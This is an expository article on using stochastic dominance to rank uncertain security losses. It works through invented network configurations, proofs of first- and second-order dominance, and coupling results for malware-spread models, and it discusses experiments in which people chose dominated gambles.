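# Stochastic dominance as a criterion for comparing uncertain security risks

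## Loss distributions and the problem of ranking them

Stochastic dominance is a method from decision theory for comparing options whose results are uncertain. It ranks one option above another only when everyone in a broad class of decision makers, such as all those who prefer a smaller loss to a larger one, would agree on the ranking. Most of its applications are in economics and finance, where the uncertain results are gains. It also suits security questions, because a security measure usually changes the probabilities of different losses rather than determining exactly how large the loss from an attack will be.

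Suppose an operator can configure a network of 20 machines in two ways and wants the one that holds up better against malware. Rass, König and Schauer (2022) simulated such a case in *Decisions with Uncertain Consequences*, running an outbreak 1,000 times under each configuration and counting the infected machines after a fixed period. The count ranged from 2 to 20 under the first configuration and from 5 to 20 under the second. Because each configuration has many possible outbreak sizes, each with its own probability, the operator has to compare two probability distributions rather than two single numbers.

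### Describing an uncertain loss

Such a list is a *loss distribution*, which gives the probability of each loss a configuration may lead to. The loss can be a count of machines, hours of downtime or a sum of money, as long as it is one number. The table shows an invented distribution for a configuration A of the 20-machine network.

| Loss x (machines infected) | Probability | F(x) | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
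| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The third column is the *cumulative distribution function* F(x), the probability that the loss is at most x. Each entry is the sum of the probabilities in its row and the rows above, so the chance of losing at most 5 machines is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The fourth column is the *exceedance probability* S(x) = 1 − F(x), the probability that the loss is greater than x. Both functions are defined at every x, including values the loss never takes. For example, F(7) is also 0.7 because no outcome lies between 5 and 7.

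The *mean*, or expected loss, is the sum of the losses weighted by their probabilities, here 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 5 machines. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, here 0.4 × 25 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.1 × 100 = 25. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 5 machines. A *quantile* inverts F. The 90 per cent quantile is the smallest loss x for which F(x) is at least 0.9, here 10 machines. Because there are only four possible losses, quantiles change in jumps, and the 91 per cent quantile is 15 machines.

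Here, a larger number is always a worse outcome, and "dominates" always means "is better than". The economic literature mostly deals with money gained, where larger numbers are better, so its inequalities are reversed.

### Damage times likelihood

Security practitioners mostly compare loss distributions by their means, though often without using the word. The usual formula is risk = damage × likelihood. If a single scenario causes damage x with probability p and there is no damage otherwise, the expected loss is p × x. For several mutually exclusive scenarios, these products sum to the mean of the distribution.

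The concept of an expectation is older than the practice of calling it "risk". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), that usage entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an American assessment of nuclear power plants, and is now the standard technical meaning of the word in many disciplines. Current official guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also uses expectations. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) tells organisations to record a likelihood, an impact and an "exposure", which is the product of the two.

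Multiplying probability by impact can give a figure that matches no possible loss, as in one of NIST's worked examples. Security leaders at a company put the chance of an attack on the payroll system at 60 per cent on average. A successful attack would cost between $1.7 million and $2.4 million, most likely $2 million. The exposure is therefore 0.6 × $2 million = $1.2 million, although on these figures the company would lose either nothing or at least $1.7 million. The guide adds that a range is often more helpful than a single figure and gives one of $1.02 million to $1.44 million, but even the top of that range is below the smallest loss from a successful attack.

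The formula is still useful. Expected losses add up across scenarios, so a firm can total the risks in its register, and a firm that suffers many small, unrelated losses each year will pay something close to the average. The formula is much less useful for a rare loss that could ruin the firm, because the firm then has no long run over which its losses could average out.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, made the general objection that multiplying probability by consequence equates a low-probability, high-damage scenario with a high-probability, low-damage one, though the two are plainly different. They preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence, and wrote that "a single number is not a big enough concept" to convey it. They conveyed it with a curve that plots, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much.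 This curve is nearly S(x), but it includes the probability of losing exactly x, which S(x) leaves out. In configuration A, for example, the probability of losing 10 machines or more is 0.3, whereas S(10) is 0.1. Their best-known examples of such curves came from the same Reactor Safety Study.

They also held that a full description takes a family of curves rather than one, because analysts are unsure where the curve lies. In its basic form, stochastic dominance does not account for this uncertainty and treats the two distributions as given.

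Rass and colleagues report that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security discourages the formula, partly because the statistics it needs may not exist at the required precision, and partly because an exact-looking product can create an illusion of accuracy. Both objections would also apply to a full distribution, perhaps with more force, since a distribution requires more numbers.

### Equal means, equal variances

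Three more invented configurations of the 20-machine network show how much two summary numbers can miss.

| Configuration | Possible losses (probability) | Mean | Variance | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (0.4), 5 (0.3), 10 (0.2), 15 (0.1) | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| B | 4 (0.5), 6 (0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 9 (0.9), 19 (0.1) | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| D | 1 (0.1), 11 (0.9) | 10 | 9 | 11 |

A and B have the same expected loss, so they rank equally under damage × likelihood. But the loss under B never exceeds 6 machines, while under A it is 15 one time in ten. An operator who needs at least 14 machines to run the business would not regard A and B as equally good, because losing 15 leaves only 5 running.

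A ranking can also use the variance, much as Harry Markowitz and James Tobin in the 1950s described an investment by its expected return and standard deviation. This ranks B above A, since B has the same mean loss and a far smaller variance, but it cannot rank C and D, which share both numbers. The network usually loses 9 machines under C and 11 under D, but it has a one-in-ten chance of losing almost every machine under C and almost none under D. Variance counts squared distances on either side of the mean, so these two unlikely outcomes add exactly the same amount to it.

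Rass and colleagues give an example with continuous distributions while developing their own order, which compares the worst outcomes first. They choose the parameters of a gamma and a Weibull distribution so that both have a mean of about 9.735 and the same variance. The third moments, which are the averages of the cubed loss, are also nearly equal, at 933.259 for the gamma and 933.041 for the Weibull. But the tails differ greatly, and the probability of a loss above 11 is about 2 per cent under the gamma and about 0.1 per cent under the Weibull.

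For any finite list of moments, there are two different distributions that share all of them, so adding the third and fourth moments to the list would still not tell every pair of distributions apart. Penalising variance can also lead to plainly bad choices. Compare a configuration that always loses 10 machines with one that loses 10 with probability 0.9 and none with probability 0.1. The second never loses more than the first and sometimes loses less. Its mean and variance are both 9, while the first has a mean of 10 and a variance of 0. An operator who scores each configuration by its mean plus half its variance gets 10 for the first and 13.5 for the second, and so picks the first, which always loses 10 machines.

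Another response is to compare configurations on more than one score. Suppose the operator prefers one configuration to another only if both its mean and its worst loss are no higher, and at least one of them is lower. Then A is better than C (5 against 10, and 15 against 19), and D is better than C. But A and D stay unranked, because A has the lower mean and D the lower worst loss. A rule like this, which can leave pairs unranked, is a *partial order*. Ranking by the mean alone is a *total order*, because it ranks every pair if ties are allowed. A total order has to settle how much of one thing is worth how much of another. A partial order can leave that open, but then it doesn't rank the pairs whose order depends on it.

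The rule based on the mean and the worst loss is only an illustration, and the choice of those two numbers over, say, the 90 per cent quantile is rather arbitrary. A better partial order would have a justification for its comparisons, and decision theory provides one.

### Expected utility with partly known preferences

The standard account of rational choice under uncertainty is expected-utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing well given one's ends. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, a probability function gives each event its probability, and the theory holds that one ought to choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For losses it is easier to work with a *disutility function* d(x),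 the negative of utility, which gives how bad a loss of x is and rises with x. If the possible losses are x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected disutility is

E[d(X)] = p₁ d(x₁) + … + pₙ d(xₙ),

and the best configuration is the one for which this is smallest. The theory has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four main sources of trouble: infinite or unbounded values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and attitudes to risk that the theory arguably cannot accommodate.

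Damage × likelihood is the special case d(x) = x, in which the twentieth infected machine is as bad as the first. Other functions describe other situations, and C and D show how much the ranking depends on which function is chosen.

| Disutility function d(x) | Expected disutility of C | Expected disutility of D | Better configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 10 | tie |
| x² | 109 | 109 | tie |
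| x³ | 1,342 | 1,198 | D |
| 1 if x is above 10, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | C |

The tie in the second row is no accident. The average of x² equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so a quadratic disutility function can't separate two distributions that share both. The last two rows disagree, and both describe operators one might meet. With the cubic function, large outbreaks are out of all proportion worse than middling ones, and C's one-in-ten chance of losing 19 machines weighs heavily. The last function fits an operator whose service stops once more than 10 machines are down, after which further infections hardly matter. That operator wants C, which keeps the service up nine times in ten. (This function is flat apart from one step, so "rises" has to include "stays level".)

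Operators usually can't write down their disutility functions. If they could, they would only need to compute the average disutility of each option and choose the option with the smaller average. *Incomplete risk preference information in portfolio decision analysis (2022)*, a paper on allocating resources among uncertain projects, notes that the risk preference information that such models require can be difficult to obtain. In security, the person who configures the network also often decides on behalf of others, such as managers, customers or patients, who may not share one disutility function.

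Something about preferences is nearly always known, though. Hardly anyone prefers more infected machines to fewer. Many would also accept that each further infected machine is at least as bad as the one before, though the operator whose service stops at a threshold would not. The textbook chapter *Stochastic Dominance Decision Rules* explains that, for investments, full information on preferences yields a complete ordering and partial information yields a partial one. Partial information can also include specific utility values. *Stochastic Orderings from Partially Known Utility Functions* gives conditions under which the values of a utility function at a few points, together with a general property such as never falling, are enough to rank two distributions unambiguously.

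Stochastic dominance determines whether all disutility functions in a given class rank two loss distributions in the same order. At most 6 machines are infected under B and at least 9 under C, so anyone who minds infections will choose B, however much they mind them. Two functions in the table rank C and D in opposite orders, so knowing only that d(x) never falls is not enough to rank that pair. Most real pairs are harder to judge by eye because their possible losses overlap, as they do in the malware simulation. No one can check infinitely many disutility functions one at a time, so we need a test on the distributions themselves. First-order dominance assumes only that a larger loss is never better. Second-order dominance also assumes that each further unit of loss is at least as bad as the last, which ranks more pairs, but the additional rankings apply only to people who accept the extra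 assumption.

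## First-order dominance

Suppose exactly one of three equally likely attacks will hit the 20-machine network. Under two more invented configurations, G and H, the network would lose the following numbers of machines.

| Attack | Loss under G | Loss under H |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing e-mail | 1 | 4 |
| Infected USB stick | 3 | 6 |
| Unpatched server | 5 | 2 |

Neither configuration is better against every attack, because H loses fewer machines when the attacker comes in through the server. Their loss distributions are easier to compare, since G loses 1, 3 or 5 machines and H loses 2, 4 or 6, each with probability 1/3. Whatever limit the operator sets on the number of machines lost, G is no more likely than H to exceed it.

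G *first-order dominates* H if S_G(x) ≤ S_H(x) at every x and S_G(x) < S_H(x) for at least one x.

| Loss x | S_G(x) | S_H(x) |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 1 | 1 |
| from 1 to just below 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| from 2 to just below 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| from 3 to just below 4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| from 4 to just below 5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| from 5 to just below 6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

Because F(x) = 1 − S(x), the same condition requires F_G to be at least as high as F_H everywhere and higher somewhere. *Comparing Two Samples Through Stochastic Dominance* (Arza, Ceberio and colleagues, 2022) uses this form to compare the error rates of neural networks, where lower is also better. If each function is higher than the other somewhere, the two cross and neither configuration dominates.

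Crossings are common. First-order dominance ranks only one of the six pairs of configurations from the previous section, placing B above C. It doesn't rank A above C, although A has half C's mean loss and a lower worst loss. The probability of losing 10 machines or more is 0.3 under A and 0.1 under C, so an operator whose service stops once 10 machines are lost would choose C.

Economists usually credit the rule to Quirk and Saposnik's *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions* (1962) and to two 1969 papers that also covered second-order dominance, Hadar and Russell's *Rules for Ordering Uncertain Prospects* and Hanoch and Levy's *The Efficiency Analysis of Choices Involving Risk*. Statisticians had used the same relation since the 1940s, calling one random quantity "stochastically smaller" than another. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* dates the earliest uses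 to 1932 but finds extensive use only from 1969–1970 onwards.

### Equivalent forms and a proof

The definition has three other forms, and each is convenient for a different purpose.

First-order dominance can also be stated in terms of quantiles: G dominates H if its quantile is no higher at every level and lower at some level. The 50 per cent quantiles of G and H are 3 and 4 machines, and the 90 per cent quantiles are 5 and 6. The quantile condition follows from the definition because a cumulative distribution function that is nowhere lower reaches any given level at the same loss or a smaller one. An operator who already compares "the loss we stay within nine times in ten" can therefore check dominance by making the same comparison at every level instead of only at 90 per cent. Dominance depends on the order of the losses and not on the size of the gaps between them, so the ranking stays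 the same under any conversion of machines into money in which losing more machines costs more.

Dominance can also be defined in terms of expected utility. G dominates H exactly when the two distributions differ and G's expected disutility is no higher than H's under every disutility function d that never decreases. Comparing the two curves therefore tests all of these functions at once.

The proof starts with disutility functions that have a single step. Let d_t(x) be 1 if x is greater than t and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability that the loss is greater than t, which is S(t). If G has no higher expected disutility than H under every disutility function that never decreases, this holds for each d_t, so S_G(t) ≤ S_H(t) at every t.

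The other direction builds any given d out of such steps. List all the losses that are possible under either configuration in increasing order, x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ. The disutility of a loss is d(x₀), plus the rise d(x₁) − d(x₀) if the loss is greater than x₀, plus the rise d(x₂) − d(x₁) if it is greater than x₁, and so on. Taking the average of each term gives

E[d(X)] = d(x₀) + [d(x₁) − d(x₀)] S(x₀) + … + [d(xₙ) − d(xₙ₋₁)] S(xₙ₋₁).

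No bracket is negative, because d never decreases. Replacing H's exceedance probabilities with G's lower ones therefore cannot increase the sum, which completes the proof for finitely many losses. For continuous losses, increasingly fine step functions approximate d, and the result still holds as long as both expectations exist.

With d(x) = x², for example, the expected disutility is 35/3 for G and 56/3 for H, a difference of 7. The two exceedance probabilities differ by 1/3 from 1 to 2, from 3 to 4 and from 5 to 6, and x² rises by 3, 7 and 11 on these intervals, so the formula also gives (3 + 7 + 11)/3 = 7.

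If d rises everywhere, G has strictly lower expected disutility than H. If d is flat in places, their expected disutilities can be equal. For example, an operator who only cares whether more than 2 machines fail is indifferent between G and H, since the probability of that is 2/3 under both.

Setting d(x) = x shows that a dominant configuration always has the lower mean. Its minimum and maximum possible losses are also no higher than its rival's. Comparing these three values is often enough to rule out dominance. A has a lower mean than D but a higher maximum loss, so neither can dominate the other.

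The last form constructs both losses from one random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, by taking the quantiles of G and H at level U. If U is at most 1/3, G's loss is 1 machine and H's is 2. If U is between 1/3 and 2/3, the losses are 3 and 4, and above that they are 5 and 6. Each loss still has its own distribution, and G's loss is never larger than H's. Mathematicians call a joint construction like this a *coupling*. Conversely, if both losses can be produced from one random source so that G's never exceeds H's, then H's loss is greater than x whenever G's is, so S_G(x) ≤ S_H(x).

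The coupling is only a device for comparing distributions. The actual losses are those in the first table, where the network loses more machines to the attack through the server under G than under H.

### Rankings that need no simulation

In security, inferring dominance from a coupling is more useful than the reverse, because it can establish dominance even when nobody has calculated the two loss distributions. It is enough to show that one configuration never does worse than the other when both are run with the same random numbers.

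In a simple model of spreading malware, each infected machine gets one chance to infect each of its neighbours and succeeds with probability p. We can draw a random number for every link before the outbreak starts, rather than as it unfolds, and let the malware cross a link if its number is below p. The machines that end up infected are then those the malware can reach from the starting point over links whose numbers are below p.

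A ring of four machines shows the effect. Suppose the outbreak starts at machine 1, and the numbers are 0.15 for the link between machines 1 and 2, 0.62 between 2 and 3, 0.30 between 3 and 4, and 0.80 between 4 and 1. With p = 0.7, the malware can cross every link except the last, so it infects all four machines. With p = 0.5, it can no longer cross from 2 to 3, so it infects only machines 1 and 2. Removing the link between 2 and 3 while leaving p at 0.7 has the same result.

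Whatever the particular numbers, removing a link or lowering a transmission probability can only take away routes for infection, so the set of infected machines gets smaller or stays the same in every run. The outbreak size under the changed configuration therefore dominates the original one, unless the two distributions are identical. Everyone who prefers smaller outbreaks should prefer the changed network, costs and inconvenience aside. A simulation is still necessary to find out how much smaller the outbreaks become.

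*Monotonic and Non-Monotonic Epidemiological Models on Networks* (Gutfraind, 2010) proves a related result about the mean. In its SIR model, each node of a network is susceptible, infected or removed (for example, recovered or patched), and removed nodes cannot be infected again. On any network, the mean outbreak size never falls if more nodes start out infected, if transmission becomes more likely or if removal becomes less likely. A result about the mean is enough only for someone who ranks risks by damage × likelihood, whereas coupling covers every disutility function that never falls as damage grows.

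The guarantee requires the comparison to hold for every link, not just on average. Gutfraind notes that a network with higher average transmissibility need not have the larger mean outbreak, because the most important links may be bridges between otherwise separate parts. If an operator tightens fifty links inside two departments but loosens the one link between them, the average falls, but a smaller outbreak is not guaranteed. Nor is there a guarantee about which of two networks will have the smaller outbreak if each has links the other lacks.

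#### Where the random numbers have to sit

In more realistic models, the infection takes time to cross a link, and machines stay infectious for random periods. Whether the coupling works then depends on how one sets up the random numbers. Attaching random events to clock time, which is the natural choice, can make the larger network look safer. Suppose a machine is cleaned at 5 o'clock and its link to the next machine transmits at 6. If the malware reaches the first machine at 5:30, after the cleaning, it spreads to the next machine at 6. If an extra link lets the malware arrive at 4 instead, the cleaning at 5 removes the first machine from the outbreak before the link transmits, and the next machine escapes infection.

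Dominance can still hold despite this run, which only shows that the random numbers should not be tied to clock time. Bethuelsen, Broman and Modée (2026), in *The Zombie Infection Model*, prove dominance for the SIR model by tying the random numbers to nodes and links. Each node has a random duration of infection and each link a random delay, and both start to count only when the infection arrives. If a machine catches the malware earlier, everything that follows also happens earlier, and the machine still infects the same neighbours. With this coupling, removing links, lowering the infection rate, speeding up recovery or starting with a smaller set of infected nodes never enlarges the set of nodes that the infection has reached by any given time.

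*Travel Bans vs. Other Disease Mitigation Measures* (2025) uses a similar construction to turn the timed model back into a question of routes. It draws an arrow from node i to node j whenever i's transmission delay to j is no longer than i's infectious period, and makes the arrow's length equal to the delay. The infected nodes are those that can be reached from the starting point by following the arrows, and the length of the shortest route to each node is the time it takes to become infected.

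#### Models in which fewer links do not help

The argument assumes that infected machines and links only spread the malware, and it fails if they can also trigger a defence. Bethuelsen and colleagues mainly study such a model, in which infected nodes never recover by themselves. Each contest between an infected node and a susceptible neighbour ends with either the neighbour infected or the infected node removed, so an extra neighbour is both another target and another defender. The researchers found that a higher infection rate always helps the infection spread on tree-shaped networks (if the initially infected nodes form at most two connected groups), but not on networks in general. They also construct pairs of infinite networks in which the larger contains every node and link of the smaller, plus some more, yet only the smaller can have an unlimited outbreak.

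Gutfraind gives a version closer to how people in an office might behave. Any susceptible node with two or more infected neighbours cuts all its links for the rest of the outbreak. In a small network where transmission is nearly certain, two early infections are enough to make the remaining nodes disconnect. If one of those two is immunised, the others have only one infected neighbour, stay connected and catch the infection, so immunisation increases the total number of infections. Gutfraind knew of no data on how often this happens in practice. For malware, it seems plausible wherever detection depends on several machines behaving abnormally at once, and an operator with such a system can't assume that removing links is safe.

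### Comparing networks by their degrees

Operators often want to compare networks that differ by more than the removal of links, or whose exact wiring they do not know. They may still know the *degree distribution*, which gives the probability that a randomly chosen node has any given number of neighbours. *A Stochastic Model for Quantitative Security Analyses of Networked Systems* (Li, Parker and Xu, 2016) applied first-order dominance to these distributions.

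Their nodes are vulnerabilities or vulnerable systems, and they alternate between being secure and being compromised. A secure node falls to a direct attack at rate α and to each compromised neighbour at rate γ. A compromised node returns to the secure state at rate β + η, where β stands for detection and η for all other reasons. If q is the long-run probability that a randomly chosen node is compromised and K is its number of compromised neighbours, the model gives

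1/q − 1 = E[(β + η)/(α + γK)].

The left side is the ratio of secure time to compromised time. If the degrees increase in the sense of first-order dominance, so that for every number d, more nodes have more than d neighbours, then K increases in the same sense. The fraction on the right falls as K rises, so by the step-function argument its expectation falls, and q must rise to keep the two sides equal. The network with smaller degrees is therefore more secure.

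Li and colleagues work this out for common types of network. If every node has the same degree, a lower degree is better, and if links form at random, a lower link probability is better. In a power-law network, where a few nodes have very many neighbours, a larger exponent is better because it makes such nodes rarer. They also compare some networks of different types. A network in which every node has g neighbours, for instance, is more secure than a power-law network whose smallest degree is g or more. They stress that a lower average degree is not enough for any of these conclusions.

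Their simulations of 2,000-node networks support the rankings for equal degrees and for random links. For power-law networks, the simulation section describes those with *smaller* exponents as more secure, which contradicts their theorem. The theorem orders the degrees correctly, because the probability of having more than d neighbours shrinks as the exponent grows, so the description is probably a slip. The power-law test was also weak, because the three networks had exponents between 1.421 and 1.429, and the authors had picked them out of almost 3,000 to get similar average degrees.

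These results are less certain than the ones from removing links. The equation assumes that a node's neighbours are compromised independently, each with the same probability q, but well-connected nodes are compromised more often and compromised nodes tend to cluster. Two networks with identical degrees can also have very different bridges. *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Systems* (2017) raises another difficulty for systems with several types of node. If a failing node does not always infect its neighbours, ordered degree distributions do not guarantee that the numbers of neighbours it infects are also ordered.

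### Is it irrational to choose a dominated option?

The equivalence with expected disutility gives anyone who accepts expected-utility theory a reason to avoid dominated options. There is also an argument that does without most of the theory. It has three premises:

- A larger loss is worse than a smaller one.
- Only the probabilities of the losses matter, and it makes no difference which event leads to which loss.
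- Improving the result of one event while leaving the others alone never makes a configuration worse.

Since only the probabilities matter, H is exactly as good as a rearranged configuration that loses 2 machines to phishing, 4 to the USB stick and 6 to the server. G loses 1, 3 and 5 to the same attacks. Reducing the loss from each attack in turn changes the rearranged configuration into G, and no step makes it worse. If reducing every loss is an actual improvement, as the first premise suggests, G is better than the rearranged configuration and so better than H.

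The same argument works for any dominated option. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) presents it in terms of states of the world. If we divide the possibilities finely enough into equally likely states, we can always rearrange the outcomes so that the dominant option does at least as well in every state and better in some. This is the same coupling as before, with the values of U as the states.

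The original table seems to count against the premise about probabilities. If the attack comes through the server, G loses 5 machines where H would have lost 2, and the operator who chose G has to explain this to management. The dominant option can look even worse when the losses are paired with the attacks differently. If G lost 3, 5 and 1 machines to the three attacks and H lost 2, 4 and 6, G would still dominate, but H would do better against two of the three attacks. An operator who chooses the option more likely to turn out better would therefore choose H.

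A defender of the premise can reply that the server attack is no more likely than the others, and that losing 5 machines to it is no worse than losing 5 to a USB stick. The saving of 3 machines there is matched exactly elsewhere. If the operator minds losing machines to the server attack more, the table has left something out. Tarsney makes this point about lottery tickets, arguing that anyone who would rather win nothing with one ticket than with another should give the two results different values, and then the dominance may disappear.

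In security, the table often leaves out some losses. Suppose the server attack also takes down 12 machines at a second site, whichever configuration the operator has chosen. The total losses are then 1, 3 and 17 under G and 4, 6 and 14 under H. Losses can exceed 14 only under G, so the two distributions cross and neither dominates the other. The premise is reasonable for total losses, but it can mislead an operator who applies it to one network while the same event causes damage elsewhere. Other losses that are independent of the attack preserve the ranking, because adding the same independent amount to both sides of a coupling leaves G's loss no larger than H's.

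The probabilities must also be those that apply once the configuration is in place, because attackers respond to defences. If attackers learn that the network runs G and always come through the server, the network loses 5 machines every time, and G no longer dominates H, assuming H would still face all three attacks equally often.

The other premises have similar exceptions. If an insurance policy pays only for large incidents, losing 11 machines may cost the firm less than losing 9. Comparing losses net of insurance resolves this. Once the loss is fully described, it is harder to find a case in which someone has a good reason to prefer more of it.

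Tarsney adds informally that, however good the dominated option might turn out to be, the dominant one is at least as likely to be at least that good. He calls the principle "almost entirely uncontroversial in normative decision theory", and the argument above helps explain why, since it requires neither a disutility function nor a view about how much risk is acceptable. He also defends the much stronger claim that any undominated option is permissible, but the argument above supports only the claim that nobody should choose a dominated option.

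### Decision rules that violate dominance

Some popular rules break the principle. The operator in the previous section scored configurations by their mean plus half their variance, and preferred a certain loss of 10 machines to losing 10 with probability 0.9 and none otherwise. Reducing the weight on variance to 0.2 does not fix this. The certain loss then scores 10 and the other configuration scores 9 + 0.2 × 9 = 10.8, so the operator still prefers the certain loss, even though it is dominated.

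A score that adds the weighted variance to the mean loss can favor a dominated configuration, however small the positive weight. Suppose one configuration loses L for certain, and another loses L except for a small probability r of losing nothing. The second dominates the first. Its chance of losing nothing lowers the mean by rL but raises the variance by r(1 − r)L², because unusually low losses also increase the variance. With a weight k on the variance, the second configuration gets the worse score whenever kL(1 − r) is greater than 1, which happens for any positive k once L is large enough.

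Departures from expected utility need not have this fault. *Rank-dependent utility*, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, allows for people who give extra weight to unlikely extreme outcomes. It replaces each exceedance probability in the formula for expected disutility by a transformed value w(S), where w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1:

d(x₀) + [d(x₁) − d(x₀)] w(S(x₀)) + … + [d(xₙ) − d(xₙ₋₁)] w(S(xₙ₋₁)).

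The proof for expected disutility still applies. Lower exceedance probabilities give lower values of w, and the brackets are still not negative, so the sum cannot rise. *Cumulative prospect theory*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 as a description of how people choose, treats gains and losses separately but transforms probabilities in the same way, so it also respects dominance. Tarsney reports that the philosopher Lara Buchak's more recent theory of risk-weighted expected utility does too, and that he knows of no widely discussed normative theory that violates dominance.

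The original prospect theory of 1979 transformed the probability of each outcome separately, which leads to violations of first-order dominance. Suppose someone treats a probability of 0.05 as if it were 0.1. A configuration with twenty equally likely losses, all slightly different and all between 9 and 10, then gets a total weight of 2 and a score of about 19. It looks far worse than a certain loss of 10, even though each of its possible losses is smaller than 10. Tarsney says that such violations were largely why the cumulative version replaced the original.

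### People who choose dominated gambles

People's actual choices may not follow first-order dominance. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, tested Birnbaum's 1997 recipe for constructing gambles that would lead people to choose the dominated option. The prizes in these gambles are gains, so larger numbers are better.

The recipe starts with a gamble that pays $96 with probability 0.9 and $12 with probability 0.1. Splitting the 0.1 chance of $12 into two smaller chances and raising the prize for one of them to $14 makes a better gamble. Splitting the original 0.9 chance of $96 in the same way and lowering one prize to $90 makes a worse one.

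| Gamble | Prizes (probability) |
|---|---|
| Better | $12 (0.05), $14 (0.05), $96 (0.90) |
| Worse | $12 (0.10), $90 (0.05), $96 (0.85) |

The better gamble dominates the starting gamble, which dominates the worse one, even though two of the three prizes listed for the worse gamble are large and two of the three for the better gamble are small.

One hundred undergraduates worked through booklets of 134 choices. For each pair, they circled the gamble they preferred and wrote down how much they would pay to have it instead of the other. Four of the choices, scattered among the rest, followed the recipe. In the pair above, 73 students chose the dominated gamble. The rates in the other three pairs were 61, 73 and 73 per cent, for 70 per cent overall. Forty-one students chose the dominated gamble all four times, and only 9 never did. On average, the students offered about $8 to get the dominated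 gamble instead of the dominant one.

Carelessness does not explain this, because random guessing would give rates near 50 per cent and all four were significantly higher. The booklets also contained 12 pairs in which the dominance was obvious, for example because the gambles were identical except for one higher prize. The same students chose the dominated gamble only 4 per cent of the time in those pairs. In an earlier experiment, published in 1986, Tversky and Kahneman disguised the dominance differently, and 58 per cent of 124 people chose the dominated gamble, a rate too close to 50 per cent to rule out chance.

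Birnbaum and Navarrete had predicted the result from a model in which splitting an outcome into two can increase its total weight. With parameters from an earlier study, the model gives the better gamble a value of $56.99 and the worse one a value of $63.23. Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory cannot produce this reversal with any weighting function, because they give a prize the same total weight whether it appears as one entry or is split into two. So the experiment is strong evidence against both theories as descriptions of behaviour, at least for gambles in this format.

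It is much weaker evidence against dominance as a standard for good choices. The students almost always followed the principle when they could see that it applied, which suggests that they overlooked the dominance in the other pairs rather than objected to the principle. Exceedance probabilities make the dominance easy to see. The choices were also hypothetical, so the students lost nothing by making a mistake.

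| Chance of winning | Better gamble | Worse gamble |
|---|---|---|
| more than $12 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| more than $14 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| more than $90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

A list of security scenarios is laid out much like these gambles, with one probability and one loss per line. If one team enters a severe outbreak as a single line and another splits it into two, people who compare the lists by eye may well make the students' mistake, but splitting a line doesn't change the exceedance probabilities.

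## Second-order dominance for losses

Under configuration J of the 20-machine network, an outbreak always infects 10 machines. Under configuration K, it infects either none or all 20, with equal chance. Both have a mean loss of 10, and first-order dominance doesn't rank them, because J is more likely to lose more than 5 machines and K is more likely to lose more than 15. As *Nonparametric two-sample tests for increasing convex order* (2009) points out, first-order dominance can never rank two different distributions with the same mean. Many operators would still choose J, since they would rather lose half the network than risk losing all of it. Second-order dominance is the criterion for people with that preference.

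It uses the *expected excess*, the average amount by which the loss overshoots a threshold t, counting zero when it does not:

e(t) = E[max(X − t, 0)].

J *second-order dominates* K if e_J(t) ≤ e_K(t) at every threshold t and e_J(t) < e_K(t) for at least one.

| Threshold t | e_J(t) | e_K(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

At t = 5, for example, K exceeds t by 15 machines half the time, so its average excess is 7.5 machines. Both functions are linear between the rows and equal below 0 and above 20, so J dominates K.

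The expected excess e(t) is also the area under S(x) to the right of t. For example, a loss of 8 machines exceeds a threshold of 5 by 3, which is the number of whole-number levels s from 5 upwards (5, 6 and 7) that the loss is greater than. The probability that the loss is greater than s is S(s), so averaging this count over all outcomes gives e(5) = S(5) + S(6) + S(7) + … for losses in whole machines. For losses of any size, the sum becomes the area. Configuration A from the first section has S(x) = 0.3 from 5 to 10 and 0.1 from 10 to 15, so e(5) = 5 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.1 = 2. If one loss's exceedance probability is never higher than another's, the area under it to the right of any threshold is never larger, so first-order dominance implies second-order dominance.

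In *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One*, Guéant (2026) gives the same formula and explains what it means in insurance. Under a stop-loss contract, the insurer pays the part of the loss above t, and e(t) is the premium that just covers the expected payments. One configuration therefore dominates another when its premium is no higher at any t and lower at some t. Actuaries call this ranking the *stop-loss order*. It excludes losses with an infinite mean because the premium must be finite.

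*A simple geometric proof that comonotonic risks have the convex-largest sum* adds that the order still holds under compounding, which means summing a random number of independent losses. If outbreaks are independent and equally frequent under both configurations, an operator who has ranked the configurations by the loss from one outbreak has also ranked them by the total loss for the year.

### Convex disutility and risk aversion

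Second-order dominance is also linked to expected disutility, but for a smaller class of functions than in the previous section. J dominates K exactly when the two distributions differ and J's expected disutility is no higher than K's under every disutility function that never decreases and is *convex*, meaning that each further unit of loss is at least as bad as the one before.

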